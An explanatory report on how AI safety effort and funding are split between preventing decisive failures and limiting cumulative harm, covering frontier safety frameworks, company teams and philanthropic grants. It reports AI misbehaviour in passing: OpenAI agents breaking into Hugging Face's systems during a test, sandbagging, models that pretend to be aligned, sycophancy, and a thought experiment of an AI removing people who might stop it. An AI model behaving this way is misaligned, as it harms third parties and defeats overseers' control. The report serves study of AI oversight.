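# How AI safety effort is divided between preventing decisive failures and limiting cumulative harm

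## What are the two kinds of safeguard, and what is being divided?

AI safety is the field of research, engineering and policy aimed at preventing harm from artificial intelligence. People in AI companies, universities, charities and government agencies work on it. An AI system could do irreparable damage within weeks, for example by helping a terrorist group make a pandemic virus or by slipping out of its developer's control. AI systems could also do damage slowly, through millions of bad answers, scam calls and lost jobs, until courts, labour markets and news media work noticeably worse.

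A *decisive failure* is a single event or short chain of events that AI causes or enables and that does catastrophic, irreversible damage. *Cumulative harm* is damage that builds up from many AI-related harms, none of them catastrophic alone.

Safeguards against these harms also differ in where they act. A *model-level safeguard* acts on an AI system or inside the company that develops it. Examples are alignment training, which shapes a model's behaviour to fit human intentions, and limits on who may use the model. A *societal safeguard*, such as disease surveillance, patched infrastructure or labour policy, acts outside the AI system. Many societal safeguards aim for *resilience*, the ability of a society or system to absorb a shock, keep working and recover.

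### Two routes to catastrophe

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh drew the distinction between decisive and accumulative risk in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), and later writers have taken it up. Existential risk here means the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. She wrote against the habit of treating this risk as separate from AI's social harms. Her example is the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2023 that the worries of Timnit Gebru, a critic of AI's social effects, were different from his because they were not existentially serious.

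The conventional view, which Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, is that AI could cause "abrupt large-scale events" that wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In this view, the cause is usually a superintelligence, an AI system that surpasses human intelligence. Her own accumulative hypothesis is that "a series of smaller, lower-severity disruptions" could weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

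The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser illustrates the decisive route. Designers give a superintelligence the harmless goal of making as many paperclips as possible. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and controls more resources, so the machine takes over factories and power supplies and removes the people who might stop it.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario called "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, by 2040 fake media have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, distrust hampers every attempt to restore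 order, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

She sets the routes apart on three points:

- **Source of the disturbance.** On the decisive route it is one superintelligence. On the accumulative route it is many separate AI systems, each causing local trouble.
- **How it spreads.** A superintelligence can reach nearly every part of the economy and its infrastructure. Smaller disruptions pass along particular links between institutions.
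- **How the catastrophe develops.** A superintelligence that gains computing power gets better at gaining more, with nothing to check it, so events accelerate in one direction. Smaller disruptions interact over time and wear down society's capacity to correct itself, so that each new shock is more likely to deepen the trouble than to pass.

These differences lead her to propose central oversight of advanced AI alongside dispersed monitoring of particular sectors.

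Cumulative harm can still end in a sudden collapse. A historian in the MISTER scenario would probably date the collapse to the day of the cyberattack. The case counts as cumulative because the same attack would have caused only a temporary disruption in a healthier society.

Kasirzadeh's hypotheses also cover less than the terms decisive failure and cumulative harm. A pandemic that terrorists start with AI's help is a decisive failure even if no superintelligence exists, though she allows that narrower systems with extreme abilities could take the place of superintelligence in her argument. Cumulative harm includes a lasting decline in the quality of public debate, whether or not it leads to collapse.

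Both scenarios are thought experiments, and neither comes with a probability. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, and she wants computer simulations to test it. She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. COVID-19 showed how fast a shock travels, but most economies and supply chains then recovered, so it doesn't show that a shock could cause the permanent damage an existential catastrophe requires.

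### Structural risk and gradual disempowerment

An older way of sorting AI risks separates misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm, from accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected that both categories cover only the last step in a chain of causes. They asked analysts to also consider how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings, and how incentives shape the technology in turn. *Structural risk* arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, with no single faulty system or malicious user to blame. Under their test, a cause is structural if the danger would not have been much smaller had one engineer been more careful or one user less malicious.

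Commercial pressure can cause what looks like an accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed a person in 2018, investigators found that it had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an over-sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. Uber's new chief executive was reportedly considering cutting the unit at the time.

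Structural risk can lead to decisive failures as well as cumulative harm, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe's discussion of nuclear weapons shows. Deterrence depends on each state's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI made hidden missiles and submarines easy to track, a state that feared losing them might escalate first in a crisis, even with purely defensive aims. The result could be nuclear war, without any AI system malfunctioning or anyone misusing one. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *clarifications about structural risk from ai*, notes that structural risk also overlaps with accidents and misuse, since structural causes play some part in those too.

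*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a risk that is both structural and cumulative. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well today partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that needs its citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, companies and states that keep humans in charge lose ground to those that do not, and governments have less reason to look after their citizens. States that live on oil revenue already depend less on their citizens and can heed them less. AI may also follow existing harmful incentives, such as making media addictive, more effectively than people do. Trouble in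 one system then spreads to the others, because economic power buys political influence and political influence protects economic power. The end point is a permanent loss of human influence, in which people might struggle to meet even basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because this could happen even if every system did what its owner asked.

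Unlike Kasirzadeh's argument, this one needs no triggering event. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that pushes back, such as political conflict and organised resistance. This criticism is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative route includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice the process and stop it. They answer that companies would spend their growing wealth on shaping policy and public opinion. But this assumes that the companies would win the conflict, and Jedlička is right that neither paper includes a detailed analysis of that conflict.

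The career advice organisation 80,000 Hours raises another doubt in its problem profile *Gradual disempowerment*. If people avoid the other dangers of advanced AI, the AI systems themselves might help them through this one. 80,000 Hours says it is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, but still thinks more people should study them.

### Four kinds of safeguard

As a rough shorthand, technical work addresses decisive failures and social policy addresses cumulative harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual loss of control as a risk that involves many AI systems and has no single defining event. It concludes that much of the protection has to come downstream of the models, through how society adopts AI and provides for people's economic needs. Most of the remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest are of this kind.

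As a general rule the shorthand fails, because what a safeguard protects against and where it acts are separate matters. All four combinations exist.

| | Model-level safeguard | Societal safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| **Against decisive failure** | Testing a model before release for the ability to help make biological weapons; confining an AI agent so that it cannot reach the internet | Disease surveillance that detects a new pathogen early; controls on the raw materials for biological weapons |
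| **Against cumulative harm** | Training a model not to flatter its users; watermarking AI-generated content | Media-literacy training; taxes on AI revenue that pay for human participation in key sectors |

Both kinds of safeguard can address the same threat, as with biological weapons. Several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations. But *Small models, big threats* (2026) cites research in which simple prompts drew harmful output from models despite their moderation safeguards, and it recommends that officials also identify and guard the raw materials an attacker would need. *Comprehensive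 AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) likewise suggests acting on the physical supply chain when people combine models with sensitive biological data. Controls on materials and supply chains are societal safeguards, and here they guard against a decisive event.

The shorthand also leaves out model-level work against cumulative harm, for which there is now some direct evidence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, using a privacy-preserving tool. The study looked for conversations that could leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user handed moral judgements or personal decisions over to the assistant. The most common severe form appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but even at a rate of one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a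 day would produce 50,000 such cases daily.

Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm than to the average conversation. A company that trains its models on user approval may therefore be teaching them *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter or validate users at the expense of accuracy. Only the developer can change that training. The study is limited in that it mostly measures the potential for harm and covers only one product, and two of its four authors work for the company that sells it.

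Some safeguards belong in more than one cell. A software patch that stops everyday fraud may also stop the attack on the power grid. AI can also be part of a societal safeguard, and *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) discusses proposals for AI-enhanced cyber defence. It also describes a tension within resilience between preserving a system and changing it to fit new conditions. After a pandemic, most people want the old system back. But if AI had taken over most paid work, a state that relied on income tax could not simply restore its old finances, so resilience against gradual disempowerment would have to mean building a new system.

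### What can be divided

When Kasirzadeh asks for equal attention to accumulative risk, she has research priorities in mind. Someone else might hear a demand for equal budgets, or for new laws. At least five things can be divided between the two kinds of protection:

- money, in the form of grants, public budgets and companies' internal spending;
- researchers and other staff;
- computing power, which developers need for training and testing models;
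- legal duties, including the *severity threshold*, the size of harm at which a law or company policy starts to apply;
- political attention, such as summits, hearings and official reports.

Effort can be measured in people, money or computing power, and counting only one can give a misleading picture of how the others are divided. Suppose that an institute employs ten people to test models for dangerous abilities and ten to study how automation affects wages. Each earns $200,000 a year, and the testing team also uses $5 million worth of computing power. The institute divides its staff evenly, but it spends $7 million on testing and $2 million on wage research, a split of 78% to 22%. The wage team uses almost no computing power because its work needs little, not because the institute neglects it.

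Headcounts are also hard to interpret because the same person can work in more than one category. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both *Gradual Disempowerment*, which proposes mostly societal remedies, and the study of Claude conversations, which bears on how companies train models. Organisations can span categories too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body best known for testing advanced models, also runs a societal resilience programme that studies risks such as the financial instability autonomous AI agents might cause. Counting the institute's whole budget as model-level work would overstate spending on that work by the cost of the programme.

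Money is hardest to count on the societal side, where much of it never carries the label "AI safety". Health agencies watched for new pathogens long before anyone worried about AI, and power companies patch their software for many reasons. An analyst who includes all of that spending will find the societal share enormous, and one who leaves it out will find it tiny. Neither figure shows how much anyone has added because of AI. The model-level side has a milder version of the problem, since a company that trains its assistant to flatter less is partly just improving a product.

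A government's safety budget may not reflect the legal duties it imposes. A legislature can require companies to test their models at little public cost, and the companies' spending will not appear in any government safety budget. A duty can also exist in law with no staff to enforce it.

Political attention is easy to observe but hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 report to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. This suggests a shift away from cumulative harm, but the new edition still has sections on labour markets and human autonomy, and about eight of the roughly fifty pages in its risk management chapter deal with societal resilience. Its editors also intend it to complement the work of a United Nations scientific panel on AI that covers the broader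 concerns, so some of the missing attention may have moved there.

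## How do AI companies divide their safety effort?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do not publish safety budgets broken down by type of harm. Outsiders have to infer the division from the companies' safety rules, reports about their teams and their published research. The safety rules are the most detailed source and concentrate on decisive failures.

### How a framework directs effort

A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published rules stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches them. It starts with a list. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a capability a "Tracked Category" if the capability creates a risk that meets five criteria:

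- plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm;
- measurable: OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
- net new: nobody could have produced the same outcome, at that scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021;
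- instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could put it right.

OpenAI found that three areas of capability qualify: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

OpenAI then runs automated tests on each model that the framework covers. The tests use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because an attacker would try to get past the refusals. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower studies, such as laboratory trials by outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, receives the results and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The company's leadership can reject the group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions.

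Each category has up to two thresholds. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can carry out the whole process without human intervention. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

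The required safeguards differ between categories. At the High level, all three require security controls, which protect the model from theft, among other things. Biology and cybersecurity also require protection against malicious users. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that only cybersecurity triggers safeguards against the model itself misbehaving.

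OpenAI's model Astra shows how much safety work a capability threshold can trigger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. It then extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with software tools, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at each step of its output and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Staff receive an alert for any likely breach of a critical security boundary, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. According to OpenAI, the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September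 in *Path to Astra*.

Suppose the tests had instead found Astra unusually good at keeping lonely people talking. The framework has no threshold for that ability, so the finding would not have required a safeguards report or delayed the release. OpenAI could still have chosen to act, since it says its wider safety work covers many harms too small for the framework.

OpenAI also has five "Research Categories", which fall between the listed and unlisted risks. For these, it develops tests and studies how harm might occur. They include nuclear and radiological weapons, and *sandbagging*, which is when a model performs worse on safety tests than in real use. None concerns employment, public debate or emotional dependence.

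Cumulative harm can't easily meet the criteria for the list. Fraud that AI makes cheaper could cost hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, and the definition of severe harm doesn't require the damage to come from one event. But fraud existed in 2021, and its victims can often recover, so it would probably fail the fourth and fifth criteria. Gradual disempowerment might pass the fifth, because people who had lost their influence might be unable to regain it, but it would probably fail the measurability criterion. A test of one model before release cannot show what happens when thousands of companies replace their staff with it.

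### Which risks the companies list

Google DeepMind calls its rules the Frontier Safety Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework and added a second document in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) says the new document explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union, and calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

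| Document | Listed risks | Size of harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident |
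| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (rewritten February 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons; sabotage by AI systems; automated research and development | Catastrophic harm; the 2023 version gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars as examples |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Severe harm, with no general figure for deaths or dollars |

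All three companies' lists include biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research, but none includes job losses or declining trust in news.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower severity threshold than the company's older document, but its $1 billion figure applies to "a single incident". If AI-assisted scammers took $2,000 each from a million people in unrelated frauds, the total loss would be $2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The definition could still include such losses, because it covers "foreseeable and material risks of severe harm" and mentions the single incident only as something included. However, the only number a company can test against is the one for single incidents.

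OpenAI is also rewriting the older document, its Preparedness Framework. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, during a test. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the rewrite was under way. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* reported on 28 September that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new practices. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that OpenAI gave another model, GPT-6 Cyber, a Critical rating in early November, so the old levels were still in use. OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement by the end of November 2026.

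That delay matters because in 2025 OpenAI expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached the Critical level, but Astra apparently reached that level before the update. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development of such a model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI held back many Astra workloads but let others continue once they met stricter security requirements it had written in the preceding weeks.

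OpenAI's publications about its new practices concern model-level safeguards. The September guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and the investigation of incidents in which a model misbehaves. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes confining models during research, monitoring them inside the company, and guarding against misuse and misbehaviour after release. This focus is a natural response to a breach by the company's own agents. The largest revision of OpenAI's safety rules since 2025 therefore began with a containment problem, and nothing published so far suggests that it will also address cumulative harm.

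OpenAI's leaders do discuss a wider loss of human influence. Chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote of preserving "individual agency, freedom, and humanity's control over its own future" in *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reported that both men strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI. The Preparedness Framework has no category for testing whether OpenAI's products are contributing to such a handover.

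### Persuasion and manipulation

A company's list of tracked risks affects where its safety effort goes, and two companies changed their lists in 2025. The first version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. OpenAI removed persuasion in April 2025. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

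OpenAI said it made the change because persuasion risks did not fit the new criteria. It also argued that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and pointed to its support for technical standards and state laws that would help people trace the origin of AI-generated content. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* assigned persuasion to other policies, including restrictions on political campaigning with its products, investigations of misuse, and the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. These policies have no capability thresholds, but OpenAI did not declare persuasion harmless by moving it there. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) therefore overstates the change a little in its headline, which describes the company as no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk.

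The move still changed what the company had to do. OpenAI tests for risks in a Tracked Category before release and, past a threshold, its Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, whereas the Model Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants. The October 2026 revision of the Spec included human agency among five core values and called for models to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

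Google DeepMind's threshold covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as the likely result. It would apply, for instance, to a model that could swing an election through a coordinated campaign, but probably not to one that makes millions of users slightly more confident in their mistaken beliefs. DeepMind therefore added another route to severe harm to its list, but left out most everyday manipulation.

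Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) also sets a threshold for harmful manipulation. Two large developers have now described a dangerous level of manipulation, which weakens the argument that frameworks should leave it out because it cannot be measured. Their thresholds do not show that either company's tests work.

OpenAI returned to manipulation in its own documents in May 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework. The framework has three numbered risk tiers each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI described its approach to manipulation as exploratory and argued that monitoring after release suits the problem better than testing before it. This argument has some merit for influence operations, which are easier to recognise from hundreds of linked accounts than from one answer in a laboratory. It is weaker for sycophancy, which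 comes partly from training on users' approval, so a developer can check users' ratings for the pattern that Sharma and colleagues found before releasing its next model.

### Google DeepMind's reasons for setting structural risk aside

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, Rohin Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind take the same view of what a developer can do. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. They sort severe risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Misalignment here means that an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions, and a mistake is harm the system causes without knowing it. They concentrate on technical approaches to misuse and misalignment.

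Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, to handle most mistakes. They leave out structural risks for different reasons. The category is large, and each risk in it tends to need its own approach. Developers are also poorly placed to address these risks, because the remedy is often a new norm or institution.

This is a reasonable way to limit the scope of a technical paper, and Kulveit and colleagues also propose mostly societal remedies. But developers have more influence over structural risk than the argument implies. Uber, for instance, could have refused to let its engineers switch off the emergency braking before the 2018 crash.

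OpenAI tries to limit the same kind of pressure in its own rules. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions slow a race to the bottom but don't stop it, because two companies could each lower their requirements in response to another company. By Shah and colleagues' reasoning, preventing that would take an agreement between companies or a law.

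### Who works on cumulative harm?

Anthropic's societal impacts team studies how people use Claude and how that use affects them. Hayden Field reported in The Verge in December 2025 that the team had nine members in a company of more than 2,000 people, or less than 0.5% of the staff. That figure excludes Anthropic's economists, who publish the Anthropic Economic Index, a recurring study of the tasks people give to Claude. It also excludes staff who deal with fraud and other everyday misuse.

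In March 2026 Anthropic combined its societal impacts team, its economists and its Frontier Red Team into the new Anthropic Institute, led by co-founder Jack Clark. The Verge reported that it would start with about 30 people. That figure doesn't show how many people at Anthropic work on cumulative harm, because it includes the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. The merger may give societal research a more senior advocate inside the company, but it also makes Anthropic's division of safety effort harder to see from outside.

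OpenAI spreads its comparable work across several groups. The company has a chief economist and an economic research team. In December 2025 WIRED reported that Tom Cunningham, an economist on the team, had left after complaining that it was drifting from research towards advocacy for the company. OpenAI replied that it had widened the scope of its economic research. If Cunningham was right, counting OpenAI's economists would overstate its effort to find out what harm its products do.

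Another group, Model Behavior, worked on ChatGPT's personality, including sycophancy and political bias. TechCrunch reported in September 2025 that the group had about 14 members and that OpenAI was moving it into the larger team that refines models after their initial training. Such a move can bring researchers closer to the people who decide how a model behaves, or leave them competing with many others for attention to their concerns. It is unknown how the move affected the amount of work on sycophancy and political bias.

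OpenAI also pays outsiders to study policy. In April 2026, alongside proposals for sharing the gains from AI, it announced a pilot programme of fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000, with up to $1 million in credits to use its models. These sums are small for a company of its size, but they don't include OpenAI's subsidies for cyber defence or grants from the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company.

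The teams that guard against decisive failures have gone through reorganisations too. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, senior staff in separate teams took over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, and the ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, had also left. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) records that OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. On either account, OpenAI still had people assigned to the risks listed in its framework. Someone has to run the tests and write the reports that the framework requires, which gives this work some protection from budget cuts, whereas no comparable requirement supports economic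 and social research.

OpenAI's new outside assessors have a similar focus. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, begun in November 2026, in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company to examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot gives these four research organisations a closer view of model-level safeguards than outsiders have had before, but OpenAI has no equivalent yet for its research on economic or social effects.

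Google DeepMind also employs people who study AI's social effects. In April 2024 Iason Gabriel and colleagues there published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length report that covers manipulation, emotional dependence and unequal access to AI. Many of its contributors worked elsewhere, so the author list can't be used to count the DeepMind staff who do this work.

### The promise of 20% of computing power

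In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured up to that date, to be used over four years. This commitment was for work on preventing decisive failures, and OpenAI made no similar one for limiting cumulative harm.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it and moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

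Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk, because the 20% applied only to the computing power the company had secured by July 2023. If its total computing power later grew tenfold, the same amount would have been only 2% of the total.

The 20% that OpenAI gives for monitoring in 2026 is a different quantity. It is the extra computing power needed to monitor certain models while they run, as a share of the computing power those models use. That base excludes most training and the work of improving alignment. OpenAI says it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research but gives no figure.

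### Counting publications

Lacking budget figures, researchers have tried counting papers instead. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 (about 12%) as work on safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities.

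Strauss and colleagues found that research at the AI companies they studied increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, which mostly happen before a model's release, while attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias, declined. They also found large gaps in research on healthcare, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features. They recommend giving outside researchers access to data on how people use released systems, since companies hold most of it.

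This is the best published evidence that company research leans away from cumulative harm, but its categories don't match the division between decisive failures and cumulative harm. Pre-deployment research includes alignment work to make models less sycophantic, which limits cumulative harm, and deployment research includes monitoring that can catch someone planning a biological attack. A shift from deployment to pre-deployment research therefore suggests a shift towards preventing decisive failures, but doesn't show how large that shift is.

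Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) made an earlier, narrower count in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*. They gathered 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 and sorted them into nine approaches to safety. They included only research on making large-scale misuse or accidents less likely, so their count does not measure how much the companies published on jobs or public debate.

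Delaney and colleagues found few or no papers on multi-agent safety, which studies what goes wrong when many AI systems interact and is closely related to structural risk. They did not expect the companies to gain much more incentive to work on it. A company profits directly from a model that follows instructions, but gains less from preventing problems between its own models and a competitor's.

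Publications are a poor measure of internal spending. A cheap paper on labour markets counts as much as one on training methods that used millions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies also keep some security research private because publishing it would help attackers. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI paused a form of training for two weeks, rebuilt its research environments and, according to Business Today, stopped 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint. A count of papers would miss these steps, as well as everyday work against cumulative harm, such as closing scammers' accounts. Both counts also end before April 2025, so they miss the persuasion and manipulation decisions and everything that followed the breach.

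## How do philanthropic funders divide their money?

AI companies keep their safety budgets private, but many philanthropic funders publish their grants, so outsiders can add them up. Most of the money counted goes to preventing decisive failures. But the totals exclude most of the foundations that worry about AI's effects on jobs, schools and democracy, because those foundations seldom call their work AI safety.

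### Totals for 2025 and 2026

The fullest list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund, which runs an online platform for funding projects, lists itself as a small funder and describes many of the numbers as best guesses.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m |
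| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m |
| Sum | about $566m | about $1.85bn |

On these figures, AI safety funding more than triples in one year. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, provides 72% of the 2025 total and 54% of the 2026 total. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient's definition of AI safety therefore largely determines how the field's money is divided.

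The 2026 column mixes different kinds of figures. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down, and Astralis's $100 million is a target from a job advertisement. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it plans to give across all its areas, which include animal welfare. SFF's $64 million excludes three themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, which are worth an estimated $6–12 million in total.

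Some money also appears twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. Moskovitz gives through SFF and Lightcone Commons as well as through Coefficient. Manifund thinks such overlaps don't change the overall picture, which seems right given how much larger Coefficient is than the rest. Double counting is a worse problem for anyone who adds up grantees' announcements instead. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters of one research organisation, including Coefficient and SFF, but doesn't give the amount from each.

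The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) figures match Manifund's. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), SFF expected to distribute $34.92 million from that year's round.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) lists $168 million for 2024, $351 million for 2025 and more than $1 billion for 2026, covering technical AI safety, security, and efforts to attract and train people for the field. Manifund's figure for 2025 is $58 million higher, probably because it includes all of a second fund for global catastrophic risks.

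The $1 billion is also hard to reconcile with Coefficient's total giving. The Next Web (2026) reported that Coefficient was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all causes, with roughly half going to global health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. That would leave about $1 billion for everything else, including farm animal welfare and more than $150 million for biosecurity. Rounding may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that Coefficient's AI figures are commitments, some of which cover several years, so they overstate what grantees will spend in 2026.

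### Coefficient Giving

In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. It said it was moving quickly because AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years, and organisations need time to hire and plan. It also wants the field to be ready for many new donors.

The September post describes four recent grants and gives their amounts, which is enough for a small exercise in classification. The rules are as follows:

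- A grant belongs with the harm and the kind of safeguard that best match its main purpose, as Coefficient describes it.
- The whole amount counts, even if Coefficient will pay it over several years.
- A grant stays unclassified if it mainly pays for measurement, training or general support that could serve several kinds of safeguard.

| Grantee | Amount | Main purpose | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
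| Resolution | $160m | Alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving | Model-level, decisive failure |
| Redwood Research | More than $70m over two years | Research on models that only pretend to be aligned, and on keeping control of them | Model-level, decisive failure |
| Institute led by mathematician Jacob Tsimerman | $10m | Bringing top mathematicians into AI safety | Model-level, decisive failure |
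| Epoch AI | $68m over three years | Benchmarks, data on AI progress and research on the economics of AI | Unclassified |

The four grants total about $308 million. Model-level work against decisive failures receives 78% of the money. The other 22% goes to Epoch AI, whose work is hard to classify because its benchmarks help people anticipate dangerous capabilities, while its economic research could help governments prepare for job losses. None of the money clearly goes to the other three combinations of harm and safeguard, and work on cumulative harm receives at most 22%.

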